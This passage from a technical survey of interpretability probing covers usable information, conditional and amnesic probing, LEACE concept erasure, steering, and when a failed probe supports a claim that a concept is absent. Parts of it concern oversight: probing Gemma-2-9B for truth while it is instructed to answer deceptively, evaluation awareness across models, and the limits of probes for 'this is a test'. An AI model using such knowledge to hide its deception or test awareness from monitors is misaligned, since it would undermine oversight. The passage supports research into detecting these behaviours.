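$$\mathrm{PVI}(r \to y) = \log_2 g'[r](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

where g′ is the best member of the family when it sees the input and g is the best member when it does not. If the label is balanced and the probe gives the true label 90%, the case scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. If the probe gives it only 10%, the case scores −2.32 bits. The average over all cases is the usable information, so single cases can be negative even though the average, for the best members, cannot.

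Ethayarajh and colleagues used whole language models as the family. They fine-tuned one copy of BERT on sentences with their labels and another on the same labels with an empty string in place of each sentence, then compared the two on held-out sentences. One dataset, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or not. Its hardest sentence was "Wash you!", correctly labeled ungrammatical. It scored −4.6 bits, meaning the model given the sentence assigned the correct label about 1/25 of the probability that the other model did. Some of the other lowest-scoring sentences had wrong labels.

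A case's score also depends on the distribution it comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues would expect "That was great!" to score differently in a restaurant review than in a film review, because g and g′ would be different models for each distribution. A researcher can average the scores over a subset, such as all prompts from one benchmark, to see where a probe does well and where it fails. That average is not the subset's usable information, since a probe fitted to the subset alone might do much better.

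Overconfidence distorts estimates of usable information more than it distorts accuracy. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of balanced binary labels but always assigns 99.9% probability to its answer. Its cross-entropy is 1.99 bits, so the estimated usable information is −0.99 bits. If the probe gave the same answers with 80% confidence, its cross-entropy would be 0.72 bits and the estimate would be 0.28 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested four language models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and found that after ten rounds of training the estimates had fallen to their lowest point while test accuracy had barely dropped. An estimate at or below zero may therefore reflect a badly calibrated probe, so researchers should also check accuracy before reporting that the information is absent.

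Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied the pointwise measure to Etsy, an online marketplace, to test whether sellers' listings had changed in ways that influence AI shopping agents. They had GPT-5-mini decide which listings to select, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text, and scored held-out listings from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later listings carried 0.143 bits more usable information about the decision, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A higher score means that the agent's decision is easier to predict from the text, which doesn't imply that the agent selects more listings. Frey and Ethayarajh also warn that when the predictive family is as large as a language model, training isn't guaranteed to find its best member.

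### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often compare a layer with a simpler baseline, such as the word embeddings, by training a probe on each and subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead. If a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words, a probe does worse on it than on the word embeddings, because most words aren't ambiguous. The difference is then negative, even though the layer contains exactly the part-of-speech information that the embeddings lack.

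Their remedy is to train one probe on the baseline B joined to the representation R, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference estimates

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R)$$

The layer's score doesn't fall if it lacks information the baseline already supplies, or rise if it repeats that information. As before, the reader must be free to ignore an input, so here it must be able to ignore either the baseline or the layer while still using the other. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a probe with a frozen random first layer breaks this condition, because that first layer mixes the two inputs before the rest of the probe can ignore either one.

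They tested the method with linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word embeddings. The table, calculated from their published entropies, shows how many bits RoBERTa's layers gain over the word embeddings, measured by subtracting separate scores and by conditional probing.

| Property | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
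| Part of speech | Subtraction | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Part of speech | Conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical relation | Subtraction | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
| Grammatical relation | Conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
| Sentiment | Subtraction | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 |
| Sentiment | Conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

Between layers 4 and 12 of RoBERTa, the gain for part of speech falls by 3% under conditional probing but by a fifth under subtraction, which makes the model appear to lose part of speech gradually. The information that fades is mostly what the word alone reveals about its part of speech, while what RoBERTa worked out from context stays readable to the last layer. Sentiment does become harder for linear readers to extract near the end, under both methods.

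In theory the conditional gain can't be smaller than the subtracted one, because a probe with both inputs can ignore the baseline. For sentiment at layer 4 it is smaller (0.090 against 0.098 bits), so error in training the probes must account for at least 0.008 bits, and differences of that size in the table mean little.

Conditional probing also helps with the dispute over ELMo's layers. For part of speech, selectivity favored the second layer and codelength favored the first. Hewitt and colleagues measured only the information that the word embeddings lack, and found 0.22 bits in the first layer and 0.20 in the second. Subtraction had given 0.20 and 0.16, so the first layer still leads, but by half as much.

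The method would have changed the puzzling result for Turkish, where BERT seemed to carry 0.13 bits less information about part of speech than fastText. Pimentel and colleagues trained a separate probe on each representation and subtracted one estimate from the other. If their BERT probe had also received the fastText vector, it could have ignored BERT, and only training error could have made the estimated difference negative.

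A conditional gain of exactly zero is rare, so researchers need a threshold. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, treat usable information as nil when the estimate is below 0.01 bits. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, they found 0.649 bits of usable information in the full tweets and 0.563 in a list of offensive words alone. The difference of 0.086 bits counts as additional information at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.1. A claim of absence should therefore state its threshold as well as its predictive family.

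### When the baseline is the prompt

The baseline can also be the input text itself. An unlimited reader then gains nothing from the layer, because R is a function of X and so I(Y;R|X) is always zero. For a limited reader, $I_V(R \to Y \mid X)$ measures whether the layer makes the concept easier to read than the text does. In the exclusive-or example, with the two signs as the text and their product as the layer, it is 1 bit for linear readers and 0 bits for readers with a hidden layer, which can compute the product from the signs.

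With real prompts, the researcher has to choose how the reader processes the text. A linear classifier on word counts is a weak reader, so almost any layer of a good language model will seem to add a lot. The same layer may add nothing if the reader is a fine-tuned language model, which can extract much more from the text.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) takes a related approach, comparing a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the label, and the ceiling is how well the full input does. The gap between them is the headroom, and Garg judges a probe by the share of the headroom it recovers. He applied this method to four well-known claims about what language models represent. The simple features were short sequences of letters or words for three of the claims and a summary of the moves for the fourth.

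One claim is that Llama-2 represents where places are. The letter sequences in a place's name explain 61% of the variance in the coordinates of world places, but the published probes explain much of the rest. For places within New York City, the letter sequences explain 33%, while the published probes explain 22% on the small version of the model and 36% on the large one, so the probes show little beyond what the names reveal. For whether a statement is true, a text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers was at chance on Spanish–English translations (49%), while the published probes were right on 97%. For a user's age, gender, education or economic status, classifiers using only the text of the conversation were 92% to 98% accurate, and the probes were 94% to 98% accurate. People or models had written these role-played conversations to reveal the attribute, so Garg concludes that the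 accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents it.

The fourth claim shows how much the family matters. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty was 74% accurate, below the 80% that Garg got by using who placed each disc and ignoring the flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%. The two sets of labels are related by an exclusive or, because a disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is theirs and white is to move. Someone who had tried only a linear probe on the absolute colours might have reported that the model doesn't track the board.

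Garg's comparisons also have limits. In these four cases he subtracts the floor but doesn't give the probe the text features along with the layer, so a layer can score lower for lacking something that the text supplies. His floor also comes from classifiers that include non-linear ones, while some of the published probes are linear, so part of a gap may come from the difference in classifiers.

He also found a case where conditional probing alone would mislead. He trained small transformers to estimate the average effect behind a collection of studies, which requires inferring how much the studies really differ, and then tested them on noisier data. With linear readers, the conditional gain from the model's activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the data had become less informative, not because the representation had deteriorated. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the probe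 still recovered about 95% of it.

Verbalizers, tools that describe activations in words, raise the same question. They pass one model's activations to a second model, which answers questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether the answers convey more than the input text. The test reconstructs the text from the activations and gives the second model only the reconstruction. If that model answers about as well as it did from the activations, the verbalizer may have been describing only the prompt.

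### A reader that learns from data

Usable information assumes that the reader has found the best rule in its family, so it doesn't depend on the number of labelled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, consider this a defect, because almost any representation looks good to a flexible reader with endless data. They define the reader as a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior belief about the parameters of its rule and updates it on N labelled examples, $d_N$. Bayesian mutual information is

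$$I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid R, d_N)$$

where each term on the right is the cross-entropy of the agent's current predictions, averaged over the true distribution.

This quantity can be negative. In a two-class version of Pimentel and Cotterell's example, R and Y are independent coin flips, but the agent starts out believing that they match with probability 2/3. They match only half the time, so the agent's average log loss is 1.085 bits with R and 1 bit without it. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits, although the mutual information is 0. Measuring uncertainty by the agent's own beliefs would instead show a gain of 0.08 bits from R, which is why Pimentel and Cotterell average over the true distribution.

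Their probes start with predictions that do not depend on R, so the information is zero before the first example. As examples accumulate, it converges, under technical conditions, to the mutual information if the agent's family contains the true rule, and to usable information if it doesn't. They use the speed of this convergence to measure how easy the concept is to extract. A codelength, by contrast, keeps growing with the dataset because it adds up the bits needed to encode every label.

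They ran 50 experiments per task on four languages, with datasets ranging from a single example to the whole collection, and compared three BERT-like models with fastText and with a random vector for each word. On grammatical relations in English, all three BERT-like models gave negative information when data were very scarce, while fastText gave positive information. The BERT-like models' vectors are long and the prior was weak, so the probes overfitted. For parts of speech, random vectors gave much less information than fastText at first, but the gap narrowed as the data grew. Exact Bayesian updating isn't feasible for neural probes, so the experiments used the single most probable set of weights, and the results apply more to ordinary regularised probes than to ideal agents.

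When a probe fails, its learning curve can help show whether more data would change the result, which a single figure for usable information cannot. In the exclusive-or case, a linear probe stays at or below zero however many examples it gets, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can start near zero and climb to 1 bit. A researcher who stops at 50 examples may be unable to tell the two apart.

### Who chooses the family?

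The main objection to usable information is that it depends on which readers the analyst allows. Depending on that choice, the two signs contain either 0 bits or 1 bit of usable information about whether they differ. Pimentel and Cotterell write that restricting the analysis to linearly encoded information, for example, "seems arbitrary". Their own measure has the same problem, because someone still has to choose the agent's architecture and prior.

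Xu and colleagues reply that their measure states its assumptions openly, "as a feature instead of a bug". Mutual information also assumes that the reader can compute anything, which is a poor assumption for most purposes. Every probe belongs to some family, whether or not the researcher names it. Hewitt and colleagues go further and treat the family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a concept. They cite Hewitt and Manning's earlier proposal that the distance between two words in a grammatical tree appears as a squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. On this view, a failed probe is evidence against one form of encoding, and others remain possible.

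The reply makes assumptions explicit, but they can still be irrelevant. "Linear readers can't extract the concept" may be true but not matter if the worry is an attacker who can train a neural network, or the model's own later layers, which are not linear. The question should determine the family of readers. Hewitt and colleagues agree that the reasons for choosing a family lie outside the theory, and they decline to name a correct one.

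A researcher can limit arbitrary choices by fixing the family before seeing any scores, much as Garg recommends for the choice of floor. She can also report results for a nested series of families. For example, reporting no usable information for linear readers and 1 bit for readers with one hidden layer is more informative than reporting either result alone.

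## What the model itself can read and use

What a model can do with a concept depends on what its later layers can extract from its representations. These layers are non-linear and take in vectors from many positions, so they can extract things that a linear probe on a single vector misses, such as whether two signs agree. But their weights are fixed, whereas a researcher can fit a probe to labels for any concept. A probe may therefore pick up a pattern that nothing later in the model responds to.

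*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares two ways of reading an answer from the same run of a language model. The researchers ask the model whether one thing causes another and, in a separate prompt, whether the causation runs the other way. A linear probe predicts the answer from a hidden layer, while the model's own final step turns its last vector into scores for the next word, including "Yes" and "No". Each pair of prompts is kept together in either the training data or the test data, so the probe is never tested on a prompt after training on its reverse. According to the paper, models can encode the direction of causation while their yes/no answers fail to express it.

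### Probes that copy part of the model

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as a network component if it is used to estimate how much information that component could extract. A linear probe therefore suits the last layer, where the model itself applies a linear map and a softmax.

They tested the idea on the attention head, the only part of a transformer that can look at several words at once. A head computes a weight for each pair of positions i and j:

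$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^{\top} Q r_j \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the vector at position i, and K and Q are matrices that the model learned in training. The probe has matrices of the same size, but it starts them at random values and trains them on sentences annotated with grammatical trees, which link each word to the word that governs it. The probe's probability for a tree is the product of the weights on the tree's links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. The probe's cross-entropy then gives an estimate of usable information, where the family V is all attention heads of that size.

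An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits or so of information about its syntax tree, based on a deep neural network. The attention probe extracted 28.0 bits from layer 7 of BERT, 27.7 from layer 7 of ALBERT and 25.5 from layer 9 of RoBERTa, which is between 82% and 90% of the total. The true shares may be somewhat smaller, because the deep network probably missed some information. An untrained transformer with BERT's architecture did not give comparable results, so training made the trees easier for an attention head to extract.

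Earlier probes for syntax in effect required K and Q to be the same matrix. With that restriction, the best result in English was only 23 bits. This underestimated what a head could extract by at least 5 bits, since a real head can use two different matrices.

Pimentel and colleagues then replaced the probe's matrices with those of BERT's own heads, and none produced weights that strongly resembled a grammatical tree. The information was available to a head, but no single head appeared to extract it in this form. Each head may use only part of the tree. If a one-head probe had failed, the result would have applied only to one head, not to the many heads and layers that follow.

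### Removing a concept with amnesic probing

A more direct test of use is to remove a concept from the vectors and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. They removed concepts with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes whatever it reads. For a yes/no concept and a classifier with weights w, one round is

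$$r' = r - \frac{w \cdot r}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

after which that classifier's score no longer depends on the text. The researchers then train a new classifier on what is left, and stop when a classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.

Deleting anything from a vector may do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. As a further check, they gave the deleted property back to the model as a short learned code and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property probably caused the drop.

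The results below come from BERT's last layer, with every word visible in the input. In this setting, BERT predicts 94% of words correctly before any deletion. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
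| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of information the model uses, since removing it lowered performance by 32 points and removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Phrase boundaries were easy to read, but removing them did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and deleting that many random ones did nearly as much damage.

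Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the effect of removing that property, though they tested only six properties, too few to establish much. They also found that the effect depends heavily on which words the model is predicting. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After the removal, it guessed "rotate" where the hidden word was "and", and "say" where it was "of".

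"Unused" in these experiments means unused after the layer where the researchers removed the property. With hidden words, removing the start of a phrase had its largest effect at layers 5 and 7, and removing the end of a phrase at layer 6. BERT may have used the boundaries there and then just carried them to the last layer. Removal can also be incomplete. After the researchers deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had evidently rebuilt much of the property from information that INLP left behind.

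### What LEACE guarantees

INLP deletes many directions without guaranteeing that the concept is gone. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly when linear readers can't recover a concept. In the paper's terms, a representation linearly guards a label if no linear reader does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss. Cross-entropy is convex, so the information usable by linear readers is then zero.

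They proved that a linear reader can do no better than a constant if and only if every class has the same average vector. One half of the proof extends the convexity argument from the exclusive-or case. Replacing each vector with its class average never raises a linear reader's average loss, and if the averages are all equal, the reader then gets the same vector every time and can do no better than a constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, a reader that puts a little weight on the difference beats the constant.

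LEACE is the smallest linear edit, by average squared distance, that makes the class averages equal:

$$r' = r - W^{+} P\, W (r - \mu)$$

Here μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that covary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes/no concept.

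Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic experiment for 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT. After twenty rounds of INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE needed to delete only 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. The layer where a model appears to use a concept can therefore depend on how one removes it. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, also favour LEACE and a simpler projection along the class averages, because INLP makes random changes to the vectors in addition to the intended one.

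Because their edits were small, Belrose and colleagues could erase a concept at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They see this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. For Pythia 12B, however, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part of speech should still do better than one that ignores context, so some of the damage probably came from giving the layers vectors unlike any they saw in training.

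The guarantee does not establish that a concept is absent. In the exclusive-or example, the "yes" pairs and the "no" pairs of signs both average to (0, 0). The representation therefore already guards the label, so LEACE changes nothing, and the next layer can still compute the label perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking a general non-linear reader without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could encode the concept cryptographically.

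The guarantee doesn't cover every score either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every "no" text, and for "yes" texts it is 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so no linear reader trained with cross-entropy gains anything from the coordinate. Yet ranking the texts by it gives an AUROC of 0.9, and a threshold at 0.5 labels 95% of a balanced set correctly.

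### Four possible results

A researcher who both probes for a concept and intervenes on it can get four results.

| | Intervention changes behaviour | Intervention changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | Readable and used | Readable, with no sign of use |
| **Probe fails** | Used, though the probe failed | Neither found |

At BERT's last layer, a probe can decode both coarse part of speech and phrase boundaries. The model uses coarse part of speech, but there is no sign that it uses phrase boundaries. Amnesic probing was not meant for properties that a probe cannot decode. Elazar and colleagues wrote that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information, and Barez and colleagues list a probe's ability to decode the property as an assumption of the method. The exclusive-or example shows that a model can use information that a probe fails to decode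 if the probe is linear and the later layers are not.

When a linear probe fails because the class averages are equal, LEACE has nothing to remove, so applying it can't change the model's behaviour. The unchanged behaviour adds no evidence that the information is absent, because both tests detect only differences between class averages.

To test whether a model uses information that a probe failed to find, a researcher needs an intervention that doesn't come from the probe. One option is activation patching, which copies a vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another. If the model's behaviour changes to match the copied vector, the vector contains something the later layers use, whether or not a probe can find it. Mehrafarin and Konstas found this in Qwen on questions about causes, where their linear probe was near chance. However, patching a whole vector transfers everything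 in it, so the result gives little evidence about which concept mattered unless the two texts differ only in that concept.

A "neither found" result could mean that the model never represents the concept, or that the model represents it in a form both tests miss. The later layers may also have a second copy of the information at another position, in which case removing one copy would change nothing.

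### Readable directions that the model barely uses

Recent studies have examined the gap between reading and use in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied an existing truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to judge statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each vector at layer 20 as a combination of a few of 16,384 learned directions, or features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one aligns with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to it.

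The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score the most.

The gap was narrower when the researchers ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, with 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own. The comparison also favored the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The probe's own features still flipped answers several times as often as random ones. The experiment shows that alignment with the probe's direction is a poor guide to which features matter,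 but not that the direction is irrelevant to the model.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading a concept with steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They built a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ measures how much vectors vary within a class. A large λ gives the plain difference of averages. A small λ corrects for the variation within classes, which helps a probe to separate them.

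The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the model's vectors. Suppose that a concept raises the first coordinate by 1, and that both coordinates also contain nearly the same large noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels most of the noise. Adding the probe's direction to the model's vectors also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

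The researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared steering effects at a fixed amount of change in the model's predictions on neutral text, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. The gain from using an intermediate direction instead of the difference of averages was less consistent. For sentiment, it was 27% to 56%, but it shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched.

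This weakens the common argument that a model ignores a concept if steering with the best probe's direction barely changes its behaviour. That direction may be a poor choice for steering. The same doubt applies to the weak steering results in the study of evaluation awareness in 35 models.

An intervention can also show that a readable direction does something other than what its label suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a phase of training in which a model's answers fell below chance. A linear decoder could tell repeated mentions from unrepeated ones at that stage. The researchers gradually removed this "duplication" direction, with random directions and a decoder trained on shuffled labels as controls. The answers got consistently worse, whereas they would have improved if, as seemed likely, the direction had been causing the bad answers.

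A probe may not track the concept it is named for. Let T be the concept and N another attribute that tends to accompany it, each either 0 or 1. A score equal to T and a score equal to T + 0.5N both rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1. Only the second score changes when N changes and T doesn't. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measures how often this happens by editing the input text. In one setting, the probes were meant to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service, and the edits changed only the opinion of the food. The training data linked the two opinions in 90% of cases.

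On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores of probes statistically equivalent to the best one moved by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service when only the food opinion changed. On Gemma-2-9B the range was 25% to 63%. Training on data without the link between food and service opinions removed most of the systematic effect, though scores for individual reviews still shifted. Across four settings, a probe's AUROC did not reliably predict this sensitivity, and the correlation between the two changed sign. Klein used language models to check the edits, and human labels were available for only one setting. The experiment tests what a probe's score tracks in the text, but it also bears on erasure. Removing such a probe's direction would also remove part of the food opinion, and a researcher might then mistake the effect for evidence that the model uses the service opinion.

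### When the model does better than the probe

For masked words, removing part-of-speech information from BERT did particular damage around layer 3, although probes could read that information accurately only in the last layers. The information was apparently important to the model before probes could easily read it. This evidence is not very secure, because the experiment used INLP to remove the information, and the rerun with LEACE showed that INLP can put the main effect at the wrong layer.

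*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) compares probes with a model's reports about itself. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write recipes without five ingredients (garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar). He then trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict, before the model wrote a recipe, which of the five it would leave out. He used 900 dishes for training the probes and 100 new ones for testing. Always guessing the most common answer for each ingredient, without using the activations, is right 77.4% of the time.

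| Reader | Linear | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Layer 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| Layer 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Layer 32 (last) | 68.4% | 78.4% |

When he asked the model which ingredients it would personally use for a dish, its answer predicted its recipe 87.8% of the time, better than any probe. The probes at layer 8 had learned only each ingredient's usual rate, so someone who stopped there would have found no information about the particular dish. Yet the later layers compute their answers from the vectors at layer 8. They can also read the dish's name at earlier positions, which the probe could not do because it was limited to one token.

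The self-report's 4-point lead over the best probe is 20 of 500 predictions from a single run. Listing ingredients is also similar to writing the recipe, so a good match may show that the model is consistent across two similar requests. Agarwal adds that a dish may lack soy sauce because it never needed any, regardless of what the model learned in training. The probes' whole gain came from soy sauce and sugar, the two ingredients whose suitability varies most between dishes, so the probes may have been detecting the type of cuisine. This problem affects both the self-report and the probes, so he trusts their ranking more than their absolute scores.

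### What a model can report

The same model could hardly list its constraints. In Agarwal's test, the untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five ingredients as ones it would avoid. After training on compliant recipes it named 0.16, and after training with a reward for compliance it named 0.07, even though both trained versions left out all five in about 90% of answers when asked what they would cook with. Adding 20 examples of the model describing its own constraints to the training data did not help. A model can therefore act on information and use it to answer one question, but fail to state it when asked another.

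Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have tried to locate the information that a model is able to put into words. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ would alter the model's final vectors at the same and later positions, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

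$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is that position or any later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's output step gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary thus has its own direction at each layer. The researchers use the name J-space for the vectors that can be built by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

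In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then swapped one concept for another in each part separately, with changes of equal size. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

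The J-space also affects reasoning that never appears in the output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

Other tasks used the same information without relying on the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in one language and swapped the lens direction for that language with the direction for another, such as Spanish with French. When asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered for the swapped-in language in nearly every case, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in the original language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often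 in all the tasks, so the model used the same readable content for some tasks and not for others.

When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked it how long the lines were, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. These results come from only eight passages for language and eleven for line length, but they show that a concept can guide behaviour without being in a form the model is ready to put into words.

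The lens measures effects on output words, so its link to what the model says is partly there by construction. Comparing the two parts of a concept's vector gives better evidence of the link, since the part the lens doesn't capture holds most of the variance but does little for report. The method looks for concepts that correspond to a single token and misses many that don't. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in a range of questions, 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer at normal strength. Number words did poorly, and they were only faintly present in the lens to begin with. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them inside it along directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words, but they can't yet tell these explanations apart.

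## How strong an absence claim a failed probe supports

If a linear probe for "this is a test" scores at chance, that result alone lets a researcher rule out very little. With more work, she can put an upper limit on what a family of probes could extract, or show how large a signal would have to be for her method to detect it.

### Why one failed probe cannot prove absence

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives an argument about what any observer can certify. A probe's reading depends only on the model's vector, so if two prompts produce different readings, their vectors must differ. This proves that the model distinguishes the prompts. If the readings are the same, the vectors may still differ in a way that doesn't affect the reading. Matching readings therefore prove that the model fails to distinguish the prompts only if the probe never gives two different vectors the same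 reading.

No ordinary probe meets that condition. A linear probe for a yes/no concept reduces thousands of numbers to one score, and countless vectors share each score. A researcher can avoid this loss by comparing the vectors directly, as Nikolaou and colleagues did when they searched for different inputs that produce the same vector. They found none in billions of pairs, so the one method that could prove this kind of absence almost never finds any.

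When a researcher tries many probes, the set separates two prompts if at least one probe does. Mahran shows that an extra observer, here a probe, helps only if it separates a pair that all the others merge. Ten linear probes with nearly the same direction therefore add little to a single probe. If no possible linear probe could separate two prompts, their vectors would have to be identical, because for any two different vectors, the probe whose weights are the difference between them gives them different scores.

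A researcher who reports that linear probes failed usually means that no single linear rule predicts the label across all the texts. That can be true even when linear probes can tell every input apart. In the exclusive-or example, two linear probes, one for each sign, together distinguish all four possible inputs, yet no linear rule predicts whether the signs agree.

Mahran's argument therefore rules out a proof that the model treats the inputs alike, but not a proof that a family of readers cannot predict a label from them. His theory also treats perception as all or nothing, whereas probe scores are graded and noisy. He leaves open whether his results extend to that case.

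### An upper bound on usable information

To claim absence, a researcher has to show that no probe in a family V, including those she never tried, can extract much usable information. Her probe's loss on new texts cannot show this because it gives only a lower limit on that information, and that limit is zero if the probe fails.

Xu and colleagues estimate usable information from the sample on which the readers are fitted:

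$$\hat{I}_V = \min_{f \in V} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} -\ln f[\varnothing](y_i) \; - \; \min_{f \in V} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} -\ln f[r_i](y_i)$$

Overfitting makes a probe's loss on its training sample too low, which makes the usable information look larger than it is. This bias works against an absence claim, so a small estimate is still some evidence for one.

How much it counts for depends on the margin of error. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

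$$\left| I_V - \hat{I}_V \right| \leq 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here N is the number of examples, and B bounds the size of the log-probabilities that members of the family may assign. The complexity term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well some member of the family can match random noise on N examples.

Suppose that no reader may give any label a probability below 1%, so that B is ln 100, or about 4.6. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 10,000 examples the second term is

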